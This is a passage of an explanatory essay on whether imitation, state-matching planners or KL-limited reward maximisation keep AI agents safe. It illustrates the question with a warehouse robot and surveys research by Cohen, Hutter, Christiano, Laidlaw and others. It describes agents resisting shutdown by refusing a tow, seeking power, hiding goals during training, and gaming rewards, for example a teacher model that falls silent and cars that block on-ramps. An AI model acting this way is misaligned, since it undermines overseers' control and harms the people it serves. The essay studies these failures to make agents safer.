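Including the number of people in the aisle could make things worse. If the driver recorded in an empty aisle, people are improbable, which gives the robot another reason to keep them out. Even if people were present 30 per cent of the time, a planner that scores each step separately would still prefer an empty aisle, because its penalty is 0.36 per step, against 1.20 for an occupied one. Only a planner that compares whole runs with the recording would treat a permanently empty aisle as a mismatch.

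To make the robot accept towing, the state would have to include the rope, and the demonstrations would have to include a driver letting someone tow the robot away. As with the pallet, the preferences would also have to depend on the current state.

These examples depend on particular numbers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means resisting shutdown. A goal estimated from a driver isn't a randomly chosen reward, so the result doesn't determine what this robot would do. Resisting a tow rope is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs strong extra premises that nobody has yet adequately supported.

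In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) connect power-seeking with active inference itself. They argue that an idealised agent minimising expected free energy would seek control, even without extra reward, to reduce uncertainty and keep many options available. Their argument is purely theoretical and concerns an agent that no computer could run. The warehouse robot's planner penalised informative images, so this reason for seeking control did not apply. If the robot had a stronger version of this planner and blocked the entrance, the cause would be its preferences about where to be.

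### The case for imitation

An imitator of the same driver would leave the entrance clear, because the driver did. Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend this reasoning to advanced AI in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, so they expect an advanced one to avoid such behaviour.

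The point about control is weaker than the point about extinction. Nobody has taken over the world partly because nobody has been able to, so the historical record doesn't show what people would do if they could. The claim that few people would accept extinction is about what people want, so it still applies to an imitator with unusual abilities. It doesn't rule out lesser harms, though, since an agent that imitates a reckless driver well will drive recklessly.

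Cohen and Hutter also respond to several arguments that a dangerous planner could develop inside an imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, points out that an imitator able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator can plan without acting on the plan. To predict someone who wants to manufacture computers, it might work out which emails that person should send, but it wouldn't send them by doing so.

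Another argument is that a hidden agent might imitate people during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter expect training to gradually remove such an agent, because during training it only approves the output of the part that imitates humans, and a component that always approves would do that just as well. They acknowledge that this is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built.

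### Could an imitator learn the wrong kind of planning?

In 2019, David Krueger raised a different worry. Human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator should learn something like that planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance into the future, while the imitator learns the same process without that limit. Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler description than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations may choose it. The optimal way to accomplish X might involve taking control of everything that could interfere.

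They reply that an imitator has to explain all of its data. It would be odd if the best explanation were that people act like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few. No human, not even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper, has ever planned optimally in the sense that includes taking over the world as a precaution. They also expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to the learned process that would predict people better.

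This works well in the aisle as long as the driver had the same options as the robot. The driver could have pushed a pallet across the entrance on any day and never did. A driver planning without a limit probably would have, so the recording is evidence against that explanation. But if the robot later gains control of the warehouse's electric doors, both explanations may fit the recording equally well, because it contains no case of the driver choosing not to lock people out. An imitator trained on many people in many situations would have more evidence about what a person would do with the doors.

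The reply relies on training that penalises the imitator for predicting actions people wouldn't take, so it doesn't cover the state-seeking planner, which has no such penalty. The planner searches for the best way of reaching the driver's states, and it might block the entrance even if its model of where the driver went were perfect. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They think regulators will need to restrict such agents. A state-seeking planner with a long horizon fits that description, even though its goal came from a human.

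Designers could make the planner more like an imitator by adding the driver's actions and the order of events to the state. If they added everything an observer could notice, a planner that matched the driver's states perfectly would look exactly like the driver. But it would no longer be free to act differently from the driver, which was the appeal of matching states.

### When the closest imitation is a failure

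An imitator's safety also depends on what it does when it can't copy the human. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

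The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures the closest imitation of the person is to fail every time. The person never stacks blocks slowly, so slow stacking has an infinite KL divergence from the person's behaviour (with the robot's distribution first). The person fails 5% of the time, so always failing has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes more dangerous than knocking over blocks. Suppose a driver brakes hard for pedestrians and stops in time in 95 per cent of cases. A robot with weaker brakes could stop in time only by slowing down earlier than the driver ever did. Stopping late would match the driver's behaviour more closely, because the driver sometimes stopped late but never braked that early. Christiano concludes that designers have no guarantee that an imitator "won't do anything I wouldn't do", because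 its actions depend on how it approximates behaviour it can't reproduce exactly.

A state-seeking planner can do better here. If its state includes whether the blocks are stacked but not how fast anything moves, stacking them slowly leads to the state the person reached 95 per cent of the time. Because the planner can choose how to reach that state, it can find a safe method that suits its own body, although the same freedom also lets a planner block an entrance.

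Christiano thinks the most sensible response is to go back to maximising something, such as an inferred reward or a person's rating of the robot's performance. But he wants to avoid some of the problems with maximising, so he also thinks it is worth trying to repair imitation.

### Maximising a reward while staying close to people

A common compromise is to maximise a reward while limiting how far the agent moves from a model of human behaviour. With π for the agent's policy and β for the strength of the limit, training maximises

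E[R] − β D(π‖model).

Developers of language models often start with a model trained to predict human text and then train it on a reward in this way. The limit should keep the agent from doing things that people would almost never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the limit can fail when the model only predicts, from data, what the people the designers trust would do. Suppose a trusted driver never blocks the entrance, but the model gives this a probability of 1 per cent because it was trained on too few examples to rule it out. An agent that blocks the entrance 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the driver. Yet the model predicts the driver well by the usual measure, D(driver‖model), which is only 0.01.

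An agent whose goal is to block the entrance every time can exploit the same uncertainty. Blocking it once would add ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the agent's divergence from the model. We might hope that every further strange action would add the same amount, so that a long run of strange behaviour would make the divergence too large.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this hope can fail for an idealised predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit halving a program's weight. The argument goes as follows:

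1. Take any program that predicts the driver well. Add an instruction to behave the same way until some new event happens, such as a red forklift entering the warehouse, and to maximise reward from then on.
2. No red forklift has appeared yet, so the new program fits the recording exactly as well as the old one.
3. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the new program keeps about a millionth of the old one's weight. Instructions for real planning would take more bits, but the length can be small if the reward and the event are simple to describe.
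4. When a red forklift arrives, the agent can follow the new program. Its total divergence from the predictor is then at most about ln(2²⁰) ≈ 14, whether it keeps going for an hour or a year.

The agent incurs a penalty once, when it switches to a behaviour that the predictor couldn't rule out. The predictor then assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing, so continuing it adds almost no penalty. More recordings help very little, because as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

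The theorem is a warning about safety only under some further assumptions. Getting nearly the highest possible reward has to be dangerous, for example because it requires seizing control of the reward. The agent has to be capable enough to find such a strategy, and the limit has to be loose enough to let the agent switch to it. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and think that more careful learning systems could develop the same problem.

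A state-seeking planner could have the same problem, because its preference distribution is also an estimate. If that estimate gives too much probability to a state the driver avoided, a strong planner can aim for that state.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that predicts text. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played a teacher. Another model rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received a reward based on that rating. The agent started from Mixtral's predictions, and its total divergence from them over a conversation was limited to 10 or 20.

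With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing in response, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let more replies fit into the conversation. With a budget of 10, it did the same less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the budget-20 agent's 89 per cent of the time.

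In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones when the budget was 10, and more frequent when it was 20. The agent's average divergence per word fragment was lower in the longer conversations, so a low average would have been misleading about how normal its behaviour was.

A divergence of 10 is enough to let an agent always do something that the model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model of people, but they didn't measure this. The experiment also doesn't test whether reward-maximising strategies are simple in general. It had only seven runs, and they discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The result supports the claim that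 an agent can adopt a simple, unhuman habit that counts towards its divergence only once, but the habit here was silence, which is very different from seizing control.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter doubted that staying close to human behaviour is any more limited than relying on reward. The commenter argued that if we know enough about a new situation to predict the reward, we can probably also predict normal behaviour. Another commenter thought rewards extend further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps towards it themselves. The same point counts against using imitation to get superhuman results, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit an agent's performance.

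Another reply compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which people alter very slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, for example by comparing summaries of whole conversations. A summary in which the teacher never spoke would look strange even if each moment of silence seemed likely given the one before. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

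### Limiting states instead of actions

Small changes in actions can lead to large changes in states, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed limiting how far the agent's visited states and actions move from those of a trusted policy. In one of their simulations, which closely resembles the blocked aisle, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed learned to block motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

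In a simulation of insulin treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. With the limit set to the strength that worked best, limiting the divergence in actions scored −73.4, no better than the trusted policy's −72.6. Limiting the divergence in states and actions together scored −48.9, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues measured closeness to the trusted policy itself, so they didn't test what happens when that policy is an imperfect prediction of a trusted human.

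Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found cases where no limit of this kind would work, because any limit strong enough to rule out exploiting a flawed reward also ruled out the intended improvement. In four small grid worlds, they compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward and a policy that did what the designers intended. They tested whether any strength of limit would give the intended policy the best score. With the KL divergence and one way of adding randomness to the policies, some strength did so in all ten runs of one grid world and in none of the runs of the other three. With another way of adding randomness, some strength did so in four or five runs out of ten in two of the worlds and in none in the others.

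Some developers have dropped the limit. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) says it is still key to training on human preferences, but reports that some researchers who train models to reason argue against using it at all. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly studies training without the limit (β = 0), using rewards that a program can check. Another approach is to make the reward deliberately pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), agents trained this way did better without the limit than with it, even though they moved far from the original model.

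### Asking instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the limit but changing the model of human behaviour. Their *pessimistic* imitator considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give "block the entrance" probabilities of 0, 1 and 30 per cent, the imitator gives it zero. Its probabilities may add up to less than one, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

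If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays close to the imitator must therefore be at least as close to the demonstrator. The agent also asks for help less often as it learns. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

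*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule: the agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is too far from those it has already asked about. The paper gives conditions under which such an agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. In the aisle, the rule works only if a tow rope counts as new under the robot's measure of distance and someone is there to answer.
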